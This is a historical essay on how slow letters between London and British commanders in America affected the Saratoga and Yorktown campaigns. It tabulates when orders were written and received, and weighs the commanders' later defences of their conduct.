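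Sir Guy Carleton, the governor of Canada, wanted to lead that army. Germain had decided in August 1776 to keep him in Quebec and give the field command to Burgoyne or another officer. The captain carrying this order entered the Gulf of St Lawrence three times but could not reach Quebec, and he took the order back to England. Carleton received it only 257 days after Germain wrote it, when Burgoyne landed in May 1777.

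Burgoyne had served under Carleton in 1776 and spent the winter in London. In a plan dated 28 February, he proposed to take at least 8,000 regular soldiers down Lake Champlain, capture Fort Ticonderoga and go on to Albany. A smaller force under Colonel Barry St Leger would join him by way of the Mohawk River. As alternatives, Burgoyne suggested turning east into New England or, if the land route looked hopeless, taking the army by sea to join Howe. He bet fifty guineas that he would be home victorious by Christmas Day, according to Age of Revolution's *A Gathering Storm*.

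Clinton, Howe's second in command, was in London that winter too. He discussed the war with Germain around early April and landed in New York on 5 July, convinced that Howe should cooperate with Burgoyne.

### The letters

Most of the dates below come from *The Narrative of Lieut. Gen. Sir William Howe*, his defence of his conduct before the House of Commons in April 1779. The Canadian dates come from papers that Burgoyne printed in *A State of the Expedition from Canada* (1780), and the arrival date of his letter of 20 August comes from *The London Gazette*.

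| Written | From and to | Received | Days | Main point | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 1776 | Howe to Germain | 30 Dec | 30 | Advance on Albany and Boston with 35,000 men | Howe had proposed attacking Philadelphia instead |
| 20 Dec 1776 | Howe to Germain | 23 Feb | 65 | Send 10,000 men against Philadelphia and keep 3,000 for New Jersey and the lower Hudson | Germain had answered the November plan without deciding on it |
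| 14 Jan 1777 | Germain to Howe | 9 March | 54 | No decision yet; about 7,800 more men | Howe had stopped relying on the November plan |
| 3 March | Germain to Howe | 8 May | 66 | Approval of the attack on Philadelphia; only 2,900 more men | Howe had decided to go by sea instead of marching |
| 26 March | Germain to Carleton | 6 May | 41 | Burgoyne must force his way to Albany and join Howe | Carleton had spent the winter preparing for a campaign he hoped to lead |
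| 26 March (copy) | Germain to Howe | 5 June | 71 | The same order, with no instructions for Howe | Howe had warned Carleton to expect little help |
| 2 April | Howe to Germain | By 18 May | At most 46 | Give up New Jersey and invade Pennsylvania by sea | Germain had sent Burgoyne to Canada |
| 5 April | Howe to Carleton, with a copy to Germain | Date uncertain | – | Howe would probably be in Pennsylvania and could give the northern army little help | Burgoyne had left London |
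| 18 May | Germain to Howe | 16 August | 90 | Approval of the voyage, trusting that Howe would finish in time to cooperate with Burgoyne | Howe had sailed from New York 24 days earlier |
| 16 July | Howe to Germain | 22 August | 37 | He was about to sail for the Delaware River | Howe had gone on to Chesapeake Bay |
| 20 August | Burgoyne to Germain | 31 October | 72 | His orders obliged him to advance | Burgoyne had surrendered two weeks earlier |

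Howe had usually moved on to another plan by the time Germain approved one. He waited 99 days for an answer to his November plan, 139 days for approval of the December one and 136 days for Germain's reply to the April letter, an average of about 125 days. On 20 January he also asked for 20,000 more men so that he could attack Philadelphia by land and sea at once. Willcox considers this the last of Howe's plans that made strategic sense. Counting this one, Howe changed his plan three times in the 123 days after 30 November, or about once every 41 days. Dividing the average round trip by this interval gives a delay ratio of about 3.

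Slow mail also made it hard to clear up a misunderstanding about troop numbers. Howe had asked for 15,000 men. Germain read in Howe's latest returns that he had about 27,000 "effective" soldiers, and concluded that 7,800 more would give Howe nearly the 35,000 he wanted. But Luzader explains that the 27,000 included sick men, prisoners and men on detached duty. Howe was counting on about 20,000 who could fight. A conversation in person would have cleared this up, but Howe might not have received more men, since by March Germain could promise only 2,900.

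### Which dates are right?

Werther's *William Howe* (2025) gives a different account of these letters, based on an appendix to Kevin Weddle's *The Compleat Victory* (2021). In this account, Howe wrote to Germain on 5 April. When Germain wrote on 18 May, he had seen none of Howe's later changes, and Howe then received approval of his original plan on 5 June.

Howe's account is more convincing on all three points. He said that he wrote the letter of 5 April to Carleton and enclosed a copy for Germain. Willcox agrees, citing the copy in Germain's papers. Howe dated the approval of his Pennsylvania plan to 8 May, when an aide brought it from London. The copy of Carleton's orders arrived later, on 5 June. Howe also described Germain's letter of 18 May as an answer to his own of 2 April, and quoted Germain's complaint about a remark in it. He had reason to present the letters in his own favour,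 but the committee he was addressing had the correspondence in front of it, and Germain was there to contradict him.

If Werther is right, the letters crossed and Germain had no chance to object to the sea voyage. If Howe is right, Germain knew about the voyage by 18 May and approved it anyway. He also had the copy of Howe's warning to Carleton, so he knew that Burgoyne could expect little help.

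### A letter inside a quill

Burgoyne wrote to Howe from Plymouth and again from Quebec, explaining that he had orders to join him. He wrote a third letter on 2 July as he approached Ticonderoga, and it reached New York on the 15th. The Americans abandoned the fort on 6 July.

Howe replied on 17 July, writing on two long, narrow strips of paper that he hid inside the hollow quill of a large feather (Clements Library, *William Howe Goes His Own Way*). His most important sentence was "My intention is for Pensilvania where I expect to meet Washington" (Clements Library transcript, *William Howe Letter to John Burgoyne, July 17, 1777*). Howe promised to follow Washington if he went north instead and Burgoyne could hold him off. Clinton would stay in New York and "act as occurrences may direct".

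Howe also planted a false letter to Burgoyne for the Americans to capture. Washington recognised it at once as a fake.

Burgoyne had the quill letter by 20 August, when he summarised it for Germain. He wrote that it was the only letter from Howe that had reached him and that he knew of two of his own messengers whom the Americans had hanged. He later claimed to have read Howe's letter as a promise to cooperate. Willcox thinks that if he really did, desperation had impaired his judgement.

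Howe had told Clinton to protect New York first, but allowed him to attack if he could do so safely. At the end of July he added that a diversion in Burgoyne's favour would be useful. These orders gave Clinton plenty of discretion. He had about 8,500 fit soldiers and was on what Furneaux, in *New York*, quotes as a "damned starved defensive". In August Clinton sent Burgoyne a letter that never arrived. Its real message appeared only when the reader laid a cut-out mask over the page.

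### The road to Saratoga

Burgoyne began the campaign with 6,740 regulars instead of the 8,000 he had wanted. Carleton refused to garrison Ticonderoga, so Burgoyne left 910 men there and went on with 5,830. He had also hoped for 2,000 Canadians but got 148.

Burgoyne was also short of transport. On 4 June his artillery commander, General William Phillips, warned him that nobody had arranged horses to pull the field guns overland. By mid-August only a third of the horses he had hired in Canada had arrived. His men spent fifteen days hauling supplies over the 18 miles from Lake George to the Hudson, and at the end had four days' food in reserve. He sent about 500 men to seize cattle and wagons at Bennington, in what is now Vermont. The Americans defeated them and then the force he sent to help. Burgoyne's first report put the loss at about 400 men, but it was about 900, most of them captured.

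Burgoyne crossed the Hudson on 13 and 14 September with about thirty days' food, expecting to lose safe contact with Canada once he was across. On 19 September he fought the Americans under General Horatio Gates for most of an afternoon and held the field, but could not break through to Albany.

Two days later a coded letter from Clinton arrived, dated 10 September. Clinton offered to attack Fort Montgomery, one of the forts guarding the lower Hudson, in about ten days. In *Saratoga*, a report he sent Germain after the surrender, Burgoyne wrote that he sent the messenger back the same night. He asked Clinton for a diversion that would force Gates to send troops away, and said he would try to hold his position until 12 October.

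Reinforcements from Europe reached Clinton on 24 September. The Clements Library's *John Burgoyne Surrenders* recounts that he set out on 3 October with 3,000 men and took Fort Montgomery and nearby Fort Clinton three days later. By then he had received a gloomier message from Burgoyne, who wanted Clinton to order him either to attack or to retreat. Clinton refused because Burgoyne's command was independent of his. He complained afterwards that Burgoyne, in his distress, had caught at "a poor miserable weak twig".

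On 7 October Burgoyne led 1,500 men out to look for a way past the American left. Gates's troops drove them back and captured part of the British camp. Burgoyne retreated to Saratoga, where by 13 October he had 3,500 fighting men and enough food for three days on short rations. He believed 16,000 Americans surrounded him. Under the terms he signed on 17 October, his soldiers were to return to Britain and not fight in America again.

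The day before, a detachment that Clinton had sent up the Hudson under General John Vaughan had burned Kingston, about 80 kilometres south of Albany, but it got no further. Howe had written from Pennsylvania on 8 and 9 October demanding some of Clinton's troops, even if Clinton had already begun his advance. Willcox uses the sailing dates of the ships that carried Clinton's letters to conclude that Howe almost certainly knew by then what Clinton was attempting.

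### Would faster letters have saved Burgoyne?

Carleton blamed the disaster on distance, writing to Burgoyne in November that he hoped it would stop ministers from "pretending to direct operations of war" from three thousand miles away. He was hardly impartial, since a decision by one of those ministers had cost him his own command. His complaint also does not fit the origin of the plan, which Burgoyne wrote himself after fighting on Lake Champlain the year before.

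Germain could have dealt with the main problem, the apparent conflict between Howe's and Burgoyne's plans, without sending a letter. He received Howe's proposal to attack Philadelphia on 23 February, 32 days before Burgoyne left London on 27 March, and could have discussed it with Burgoyne in person. He approved Howe's plan on 3 March and ordered Burgoyne to Albany on 26 March, without making clear who would meet him there. The Clements Library's *Saratoga Background, 1777* puts this approval of two seemingly incompatible campaigns at the centre of the case against Germain.

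Germain was careless, but the plans he approved in March fitted together better than they did by July, after Howe had changed his. In March, Howe still meant to reach Philadelphia by land. Werther estimates the march at some eighty miles and probably several weeks, so Howe might have finished before Burgoyne came near Albany. Howe also planned to leave 3,000 men to cover New Jersey and give some help on the lower Hudson, though Luzader doubts that so few could have done much. Burgoyne's own paper allowed for Howe to operate further south once the Canadian army held Albany.

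Howe's decision to go by sea is a better case for blaming delay. Germain knew of it by 18 May, and Howe left New York on 23 July, 66 days later. Germain's previous letters had taken 54, 66 and 71 days to reach Howe. If Germain had ordered Howe up the Hudson on 18 May, the order might have arrived twelve days before Howe sailed, on the day he sailed, or five days after.

Germain also did not know how slowly Howe was moving. In May he could still suppose that Howe would take Philadelphia early in the summer and then turn north. On 22 August he learned that Howe was only just leaving New York. With a telegraph, he could have seen in June that the timetable had failed and told Howe to stay near the Hudson, or told Burgoyne to stop at Ticonderoga. He probably would have intervened, since his letter of 18 May shows that he wanted the armies to cooperate, although he did let Howe's voyage go ahead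 when he could at least have tried to stop it.

Clinton's conversations with Howe are the closest thing to a test of instant communication between London and Howe. Clinton arrived from London eighteen days before Howe sailed, and his notes record talks on several days, including 6, 8 and 13 July. The Clements Library says that he spent three weeks trying to persuade Howe to meet Burgoyne, but Howe would not change his plan.

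Most of our knowledge of these talks comes from Clinton, who had good reason to show that he had been right. He may have written some of his notes with hindsight, but he also criticised the plan in a letter of 11 July, well before anyone knew how the campaign would end. So Howe heard the objections in time to act on them. We cannot infer from the talks how Howe would have responded to an order, because Clinton was his subordinate and Germain had approved the voyage.

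Faster messages between Clinton and Burgoyne would probably have made little difference. Burgoyne's reply of 21 September reached New York by the 29th. Clinton could not advance until his reinforcements arrived on the 24th, so even instant news could have brought his advance forward by only about nine days. Burgoyne later told Clinton that their armies would have met at Albany if the forts had fallen a fortnight earlier. That seems optimistic, since Clinton had offered a diversion, not a rescue.

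### Did Burgoyne have to go on?

On 20 August Burgoyne told Germain that if his orders had left him any latitude, he would have waited near Saratoga or gone back to Fort Edward. In the speech that opens *A State of the Expedition from Canada*, he argued that the orders had left him none. Germain had ordered Carleton to send him to Albany "with all expedition" to put himself under Howe's command. Burgoyne also said that someone had erased the two alternatives from his plan while Germain had it.

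In another clause of the order, however, Germain told Burgoyne to "act as exigencies may require" until he heard from Howe, as long as he never lost sight of joining him. Burgoyne insisted that this covered only minor operations on the way to Albany.

Burgoyne had read his orders this way before his defeat. He had written to Howe from Quebec about their "precision", and on 11 July, encouraged by his success at Ticonderoga, he complained to Germain that they did not let him invade New England. But that complaint was about changing his destination. Even if Germain had ruled out New England and the sea route, Burgoyne could have halted at Fort Edward without giving up on Albany.

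Willcox thinks that orders without any latitude would have been extraordinary, and that the government almost certainly did not intend them. Germain's reaction supports this view. On 31 October, the day the August letter arrived, Germain wrote that he was alarmed by Burgoyne's reading of his orders. News of the surrender could not have crossed the Atlantic by then, so Germain was not yet making excuses for it.

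Burgoyne may still have been sincere. When he was a young commander in Portugal in 1762, a general had ordered him to hold a river crossing to the last man and promised to take the blame. He told the Commons that a state might reasonably risk an army for a larger purpose. In his report after the surrender, he said he had stayed near Gates partly to keep him from joining Washington.

Distance made this confusion far more dangerous. Burgoyne's letter took 72 days to reach London, and he had enough food for 30 days when he crossed the river. He had no equivalent of the Spanish procedure for suspending an order, so if he stopped, he would have to defend himself later against a charge of disobedience. A commander in that position needs to know before he leaves whether he is allowed to stop. Burgoyne had been in London for weeks while Germain prepared the orders, and either man could have raised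 the question.

### The order that Germain did not sign

According to a well-known story, an unsigned letter caused the disaster. In the most familiar version, told by Germain's political opponent Lord Shelburne, Germain stopped at his office on the way to the country to sign the orders for the campaign. The clerks had not finished the fair copy of the letter to Howe, Germain would not wait, and after he left everyone forgot about it. As William Knox, one of Germain's under-secretaries, remembered it, nobody had written to Howe at all, and another official offered to send Howe a copy of Burgoyne's instructions so that Germain's horses would not have to stand in the street.

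The letters partly support Knox. Germain told Carleton on 26 March that he would write to Howe by the first packet. Howe said that this letter "was never sent", and that the copy of Carleton's orders came with no instructions. Age of Revolution goes further, claiming that Germain wrote to Howe eight times that spring without telling him about Burgoyne's mission. This slightly overstates his silence, because Willcox cites a dispatch of 19 April in which Germain mentioned that some of St Leger's men would come down the Mohawk and join Howe's army.

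The missing letter probably would not have saved Burgoyne. Howe received the copy on 5 June, seven weeks before he sailed, and learned from it that Burgoyne was heading for Albany and would come under his command there. The missing letter would have helped only if Germain had used it to order Howe to meet Burgoyne. But Germain had approved the attack on Philadelphia three weeks before he promised to write, and he approved it again in May, so he would more likely have asked Howe to attack Philadelphia and meet Burgoyne as well.

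### Howe's defence

Howe told the Commons that going to Philadelphia was the best way to help Burgoyne, because Washington would follow him south. If he had gone up the Hudson, he said, he would have had to storm the river forts against Washington's whole army and spend the entire campaign reaching Albany. He added that his enemies would then have accused him of trying to steal Burgoyne's glory.

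Washington did follow him. But Joseph Galloway, a Philadelphia loyalist quoted by Werther, asked why Howe had not placed his army in New Jersey, between Washington and the north. Howe's absence also freed other American troops. Burgoyne reported in August that nobody had even threatened the forts on the lower Hudson, so the American commander there had sent two brigades to Gates.

Howe had at least been open about his intentions. He told Carleton in April that he could do little for the northern army, and Willcox finds no evidence that he ever planned to return in time to help it. Werther suspects that Howe knew London could not answer his changes of plan before he acted on them. Slow mail therefore gave him more discretion than Germain had intended. Germain did not withdraw that discretion when he had the chance, and Howe could later tell the Commons that the minister had approved everything.

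Howe resigned, and Clinton replaced him in 1778. Burgoyne got his parliamentary inquiry the following year, but the session ended before the committee reached a verdict. Burgoyne lost most of his offices. Germain remained in office and continued to direct the war from London.

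## Clinton, Cornwallis and the surrender at Yorktown, 1778–1781

Sir Henry Clinton took command of the British army in America in May 1778, and a little over a year later he asked to resign. His second in command, Charles, Earl Cornwallis, had just returned from England with a commission to succeed him, and both men expected the government in London to agree. Its refusal took about seven months to arrive. Disappointed, Cornwallis asked Clinton to stop consulting him. Clinton came to suspect Cornwallis of scheming against him in London, but Ferling (2021), in *The Troubled Relationship Between Clinton and Cornwallis and their "War" after the War*, finds no credible evidence that he did.

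In May 1780 they captured Charleston, South Carolina. Clinton went back to New York and left Cornwallis in charge of the south. The two did not meet again until November 1781, after Cornwallis had surrendered his army to the Americans and the French at Yorktown, Virginia.

### A subordinate who could write to London

Clinton had told Cornwallis to put the safety of Charleston and South Carolina first and to invade North Carolina only if he could do so without endangering them. Within those limits, Cornwallis had a free hand. Clinton also let him report directly to Lord George Germain, the minister in London, which was faster than sending reports from Charleston by way of New York. Slow mail therefore helped to divide the command between Clinton and Cornwallis.

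Cornwallis freely used his privilege of writing directly to Germain. Ferling notes that between late January and mid-March 1781 he wrote to Germain three times as often as to Clinton, who received nothing from him for 82 days. Clinton had to wait for copies of the dispatches to Germain. Cornwallis enclosed copies of six in a letter to Clinton of 23 April, the oldest written more than five weeks earlier.

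Germain thought Clinton too cautious and had been urging him since January to help Cornwallis conquer Virginia. On 2 May he wrote that he was mortified to learn that Clinton meant to bring some of the troops in Virginia back to New York. He had consulted the other ministers, and the king now commanded Clinton to make conquest "from south to north" his chief object. On 6 June Germain wrote that he was pleased to find that Cornwallis agreed with him about Virginia. Clinton printed both letters in his own defence in *The Narrative of Lieutenant-General Sir Henry Clinton, K.B.*

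Cornwallis may not have suggested Virginia to Germain, since his letters to him that winter do not mention it. Clinton suspected him anyway. Clinton also believed that London would take Cornwallis's side, which made him reluctant to give Cornwallis orders.

Clinton had no authority over the navy either. In April 1781 he wrote that the admiral at New York, Marriot Arbuthnot, had grown "more impracticable than ever".

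### Eighteen days at Wilmington

In March 1781 Cornwallis beat the American general Nathanael Greene at Guilford Courthouse in North Carolina, but lost so many men that he had to retreat to the coast. He reached Wilmington on 7 April. Greene marched south to attack the British posts in South Carolina. Cornwallis could follow him or go north to Virginia, where General William Phillips commanded a British force.

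On 10 April Cornwallis suggested to Clinton that Virginia should become the main theatre of the war, even if that meant abandoning New York. The letter went by way of Phillips and probably reached Clinton on 22 April. Ferling says a letter from New York could reach North Carolina in as little as ten days, so an answer could have arrived around 2 May. Cornwallis wrote to Clinton and Germain on 23 April that he was going to Virginia, and marched two days later.

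In his 1783 pamphlet, Cornwallis said that he could not have received orders in time. He feared that Greene would defeat Lord Rawdon, who held the inland post of Camden, then come back and trap him at Wilmington, forcing him to escape by sea and abandon his horses. This would have been a danger if he had stayed for long, but Camden is about 240 kilometres from Wilmington, so he could probably have waited another week. Rawdon beat Greene on the day Cornwallis left.

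Cornwallis also said that he could not have marched back to South Carolina. Saberton (2019), in *The Decision that Lost Britain the War*, points out that Cornwallis had repeatedly told Nisbet Balfour, the commandant of Charleston, that he would march back, most recently on 22 April. Ten days after he left Wilmington, the stores there still held enough flour to feed 1,500 men for 150 days. Saberton thinks that Cornwallis was worn out and sickened by the civil war in the Carolinas, wanted to go on attacking, and presented Clinton with a fait accompli. We cannot be sure of his motives, but his letters undermine his claim that he could not return.

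A delay in Charleston may have made it easier for Cornwallis to choose Virginia. According to Clinton's notes in the margins of his pamphlets, which Stevens published in *The Campaign in Virginia 1781* (1888), letters from Clinton reached Balfour on 6 and 7 April, but Balfour did not forward them. The letters left it uncertain whether a British or a French fleet held Chesapeake Bay, and Clinton was sure that Cornwallis would have stayed out of Virginia if he had read them. Cornwallis did receive a summary of some dispatches from Charleston, which told him that Phillips was in the Chesapeake and under his orders. He later gave this as one of his reasons for going. He may therefore have learned about Phillips but not about the uncertainty over the fleet. However, he already preferred Virginia by 10 April, and Clinton was writing to clear his own name.

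Clinton told Cornwallis on 29 May 1781 that he would have tried to stop the march into Virginia if he had known of it, but that "what is done, cannot now be altered". He left Cornwallis there, in command of about 7,000 men.

### Clinton's orders, in the order they arrived

Cornwallis printed Clinton's letters in *Relative to the Operations in Virginia*, with the dates he received them. The table also includes the two letters of 21 July, taken from Saberton's *The Aborted Virginia Campaign and Its Aftermath, May to August 1781* (2020).

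| Cornwallis received | Clinton wrote | Days | What Clinton wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 11 June | 15 | Take a healthy defensive post, such as Williamsburg or Yorktown, and send to New York whatever troops he could spare |
| 26 June | 15 June | 11 | Embark some of those troops at once |
| 8 July | 28 June | 10 | Send troops, guns and boats for a raid on Philadelphia |
| 12 July | 29 May | 44 | Perhaps return some troops, though this was not a demand |
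| 12 July | 8 June | 34 | Send 2,000 men, unless he needed them for something important; report to Clinton instead of to Germain |
| 12 July | 19 June | 23 | Send about 3,000 men if he could spare them; a French fleet would probably come in the hurricane season |
| 12 July | 1 July | 11 | Let the troops sail two days after the frigate that brought this letter |
| 20 July, at 1 a.m. | 11 July | 9 | Stop the expedition, stay near Williamsburg or return there, and hold Old Point Comfort |
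| 21 July | 8 July and a second letter of 11 July | 13 and 10 | Secure a harbour for large warships, even if it took every man in Virginia |

Cornwallis received only duplicates of Clinton's letters of 29 May, 8 June and 19 June, because the originals never arrived. The navy caused some of the delay. On 8 June Clinton complained that his dispatches had been waiting ten days for a convoy, and a week later he complained that the admiral had stopped the convoy without giving a reason.

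On 26 June Cornwallis read Clinton's request for troops without two letters that should have arrived first, in which Clinton had said he would rather make do with a bare defence at New York than hamper Cornwallis in Virginia. In his letter of 11 June, Clinton also left Cornwallis free to keep whatever he needed, but warned that New York might face 20,000 enemy troops. On 15 June he told Cornwallis to embark some men "with all possible dispatch", which Cornwallis took as a firm order. Cornwallis decided that he could not both fortify Yorktown and send the troops, and on 30 June he told Clinton that he would cross the James River and go to Portsmouth, which was already fortified.

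Clinton complained on 15 July that Cornwallis should at least have waited for an answer before making "so serious and mortifying a move". Cornwallis replied that if he had kept the troops and New York had then suffered a disaster, everyone would have blamed him, and rightly. An agent in that position tends to follow the strictest reading of his orders, as Burgoyne said he had done in 1777.

Between 11 June and 11 July Clinton changed his plan for the troops twice, or once every 15 days on average. He first wanted them to defend New York, then to raid Philadelphia, and finally to stay in Virginia. Cornwallis wrote on 30 June and waited 20 days for the order answering him. His letter was held up in the Chesapeake for five of those days. Dividing 20 days by 15 gives a delay ratio of about 1.3.

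### Why Clinton reversed himself

Ferling thinks that Germain's letter of 2 May made Clinton give up withdrawing troops from Virginia. Saberton treats it as one likely influence, but he mistakenly says that Clinton received it on 2 May, the day Germain wrote it. Mail from London usually took about two months, so the letter probably arrived around the beginning of July, shortly before Clinton changed his orders. Clinton says in a marginal note that the minister had forbidden him to withdraw a man.

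Clinton gave a different reason in his pamphlet. He wrote that when he learned Cornwallis was leaving for Portsmouth, he consulted Thomas Graves, Arbuthnot's replacement, who told him the navy needed a harbour for large ships in the Chesapeake. Both accounts may be true, since Graves's advice explains why Clinton wanted a harbour and Germain's letter why he was willing to give up so many troops to hold one.

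Germain then changed his mind as well. On 14 July he wrote that the king approved of Clinton's own plan to fight further north, where Clinton hoped to find more loyalists. Clinton received this letter in September, when Cornwallis's army could no longer leave.

### Who chose Yorktown?

Clinton first suggested Yorktown. In the spring he told Phillips that he knew of no better place to protect the king's ships, if the army could fortify it before an enemy arrived. On 26 May Cornwallis wrote that he was "inclined to think well of York". After seeing the ground a month later, he decided that he could not make it safe if he had to send troops away. He also asked whether it was worth keeping any post in the bay that would always be exposed to a sudden French attack.

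In July Clinton ordered Cornwallis to hold Old Point Comfort, at the mouth of the James, and Yorktown as well if he could not hold the point without it. Cornwallis examined Old Point Comfort with his engineer and naval captains. They agreed that a fort there could not protect a fleet. On 26 July he told Clinton that he would follow "the spirit" of the orders and occupy Yorktown and Gloucester, which face each other across the York River.

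Cornwallis landed at Yorktown on 1 and 2 August, four weeks after leaving Williamsburg, about 20 kilometres away. The last of his army arrived on 22 August, when he estimated that the defences needed another six weeks of work.

### One letter from the Caribbean

The allies had worse communications than the British. George Washington's army was near New York, where the French general Rochambeau had joined him in July. One French squadron, under the Comte de Barras, was at Newport, Rhode Island. The main fleet, under the Comte de Grasse, was in the Caribbean.

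Washington wanted to attack New York, but Rochambeau wrote privately to de Grasse to recommend the Chesapeake. On 28 July de Grasse replied from what is now Haiti that he was bringing his fleet and about 3,200 soldiers to the Chesapeake and could stay until 15 October. Washington received this news 17 days later, on 14 August, and began moving south on 19 August.

This letter fixed a place and a deadline, and Washington could not argue about either because de Grasse had sailed more than a week before it arrived. Rochambeau had instructions to serve under Washington, so the two armies did not have to bargain over who would lead. Each force could reach Virginia without the others' help. The first to arrive could wait safely, because the Marquis de Lafayette was already there with a small American army to watch Cornwallis, and de Grasse could hold the bay. Medina Sidonia had none of these advantages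 when he waited for Parma in 1588.

The plan still depended on luck. Admiral Sir Samuel Hood, sailing north from the Caribbean to look for de Grasse, reached the mouth of the Chesapeake on 25 August, found no French fleet there and went on to New York. De Grasse arrived about five days later. Hood had sent a brig ahead with a warning, but the enemy captured it.

Clinton and Graves also missed a chance at Rhode Island, where Barras had his ships and the French army had left its siege guns under a weak guard. Clinton proposed an attack on 16 August, but Graves said two of his ships needed repairs first. The ships were still not ready when Hood arrived on 28 August. That evening Clinton learned that Barras had sailed three days earlier. Barras was taking the siege guns to Virginia.

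In late September de Grasse nearly undid the plan. He heard that Admiral Robert Digby had reached New York with British reinforcements, and on 23 September he warned Washington that he might take his fleet out to sea. Washington begged him to stay, writing that if he left, the British would relieve Yorktown and the allied army would probably have to disband for lack of food. Lafayette carried the letter, and de Grasse's captains also wanted to remain. Digby had brought only three ships. The allies did now need to coordinate, but their commanders were close enough to exchange letters in a few days.

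### The battle of 5 September

Graves took Hood's ships under his command and sailed for the Chesapeake with 19 ships of the line. On 5 September he found de Grasse there. Some of the French crews were ashore or guarding the rivers, but de Grasse hurried out of the bay with 24 ships in a straggling column.

Graves spent the early afternoon arranging his fleet in a line parallel to the French instead of attacking them as they came out. The worst failure of communication that day then took place between ships in sight of each other. Graves flew two signals at once, one for his captains to engage closely and the other for them to keep in line. Hood, who commanded the rear, kept in line and hardly fired a shot. Historians disagree about whether the signals confused him or only gave him an excuse.

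Neither side sank an enemy ship, but the British ships suffered more damage, and Graves later had to burn one of them. While the fleets drifted south for several days, Barras slipped into the bay behind them, which raised the French total to 36 ships. Graves went back to New York for repairs.

### Waiting for relief

Clinton realised in early September that Washington was heading for Virginia. He wrote to Cornwallis on 2 September promising help, and four days later said that 4,000 men were already aboard ship. On 24 September a council of admirals and generals agreed that the fleet should be ready by 5 October. The date was postponed to 12 October, and Clinton finally sailed on the 19th with about 7,000 soldiers.

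Cornwallis received the news of the council's decision on 29 September and, expecting help within days, pulled back from his outer defences that night. The allies therefore did not have to capture them. On 9 October they began to bombard the town with the heavy guns that Barras had brought. On the night of the 16th Cornwallis tried to escape across the river with part of his army, but a sudden storm scattered his boats. He asked for terms the next morning and surrendered on 19 October, five days before Clinton reached the Chesapeake.

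In his notes, Clinton insisted that he would have saved Cornwallis if Yorktown had held out six days longer or the fleet had sailed six days sooner. This seems optimistic, because he had about 25 ships to the enemy's 36. On 24 September, when Clinton expected to have 27, the admirals thought only that they could get past the French.

The four weeks Cornwallis spent away from the Williamsburg area mattered more. If he had started fortifying in early July, he might have finished the works before the French arrived. He had food until the end of October, and de Grasse had agreed to stay only until about the same time. A stronger fortress might have held out until the French had to leave, though both sides would have been close to their limits.

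### The pamphlets of 1783

Cornwallis wrote his first report the day after the surrender. He said he had never liked the position at Yorktown, had occupied it on Clinton's orders and had stayed because Clinton had promised to relieve him. When the two generals met in New York in November, Cornwallis admitted that he had written the report in haste and distress. Clinton then enclosed it with his own report to Germain. The London papers printed Cornwallis's report without Clinton's reply, so the public heard his side first.

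Clinton published his own account in January 1783. He wrote that Cornwallis had marched into Virginia "without consulting his Commander in Chief" and so forced him into a campaign he had never wanted. Clinton said that he then left Cornwallis "free as air", and that Cornwallis picked Yorktown himself. He said he first learned of Cornwallis's doubts about the place on 16 October. He attributed the disaster to the lack of a fleet in the Chesapeake, which Germain had repeatedly promised him.

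Cornwallis answered in February by printing the correspondence. He wrote that he had gone to Virginia because he could not wait for orders, and that his army had been at Clinton's disposal from then on. Clinton had demanded a harbour for large warships, and Cornwallis maintained that Yorktown was the only one. He had therefore considered its weakness against a land attack irrelevant and had not described it. Clinton's promises of relief, he argued, then left him without "the smallest particle of discretionary power".

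In *Observations on Some Parts of the Answer of Earl Cornwallis*, Clinton replied that Cornwallis had wasted his first months in Virginia and could have had much stronger defences.

The letters are evidence against both men. Clinton knew about the dangers of Yorktown because Cornwallis had warned him on 30 June. But Cornwallis was then assuming that thousands of his troops would leave for New York. He did not repeat the warning after Clinton let him keep them, so Clinton had some reason to think Cornwallis was satisfied.

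Cornwallis's excuse that he stayed at Yorktown because of Clinton's promises does not fit the dates. Ferling shows that he had decided against a breakout by 8 September, but Clinton's first promise did not reach him until the 16th. Cornwallis calculated that in early September he could have attacked Lafayette with a little over 4,000 men. He could still have tried to break out after the 16th, before most of Washington's army arrived, and the promise may have influenced him then.

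A reviewer in the Gentleman's Magazine, whom Stevens reprints, thought that Cornwallis had defended himself well but that Clinton was not necessarily to blame, and suggested that the main cause was the loss of superiority at sea. The historian William Willcox stressed the quarrels on the British side and subtitled his 1946 article on the campaign "A Study in Divided Command". Ferling and Saberton are both hard on Cornwallis. Saberton believes that Cornwallis's decision at Wilmington to march into Virginia cost Britain the war, though he also observes that "clarity was not Clinton's hallmark". Saberton attributes a lot to one march, since Cornwallis spent more than three months in Virginia before de Grasse arrived, and Clinton could have withdrawn him at almost any time.

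### Delay, divided command and the fleet

If letters between New York and Virginia had travelled faster in June and July, Cornwallis would have read Clinton's orders in sequence and could have asked how many troops he was required to send. He would probably have fortified one place instead of moving to Portsmouth and back.

Faster letters to London might have made the divided command worse. If Cornwallis could have quickly consulted Germain from Wilmington in April, Germain would very likely have approved the march to Virginia before Clinton could object. A quicker post would have helped Clinton only after 14 July. When the countermanding order reached Virginia on 20 July, the troops for Philadelphia were almost ready to leave. If Clinton had known by then that London supported his plan, he could have let them sail, which would have left a smaller army for the French to trap.

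A single command would have removed Clinton's fear of being overruled, but it would not have given him control of the navy or made him decisive. He changed his orders too often for every change to be due to distance or Germain.

The army in Virginia depended on the navy wherever it camped. In May Clinton had warned that if an enemy held the Chesapeake for even 48 hours, Cornwallis would be in great danger. By the time of the surrender the French had held it for about 50 days. British admirals had underestimated de Grasse, who brought his whole fleet north. Sir George Rodney, the commander in the Caribbean, went home and sent only 14 ships with Hood. On 25 August Hood assured Clinton that these were enough to defeat any force de Grasse brought. With better information he might have waited in the Chesapeake for Graves's five ships to join him. Those 19 ships would still have faced 28 under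 de Grasse, with eight more on the way from Rhode Island.

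## Did distance make the British war for America unwinnable?

Britain lost one army at Saratoga and another at Yorktown, and early in 1782 Lord North's government lost control of Parliament. A common explanation is that nobody could have won this war from 3,000 miles away. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Orders from London arrived too late to be useful.
2. Food, equipment and replacement soldiers had to cross the Atlantic, so the army never had enough of them.
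3. The army was too small to hold the territory it conquered.
4. Time favoured the rebels, who only had to keep fighting until Britain gave up.

Only the first claim is about messages. Even if Lord George Germain could have spoken to New York instantly, he would still have had to send flour there by sea. *Why the British Lost the American Revolution* (Krieger, 2021) lists supply and communication as separate causes of the defeat.

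The answer also depends on what Britain had to do to win. According to *Redcoat Leaders Weren't All Dolts*, the National Interest's review of Andrew O'Shaughnessy's *The Men Who Lost America* (2013), the generals had to break up George Washington's army, persuade the population to stop supporting Congress, and make its leaders give up. They might have achieved the first aim without the other two.

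### Feeding an army from Cork

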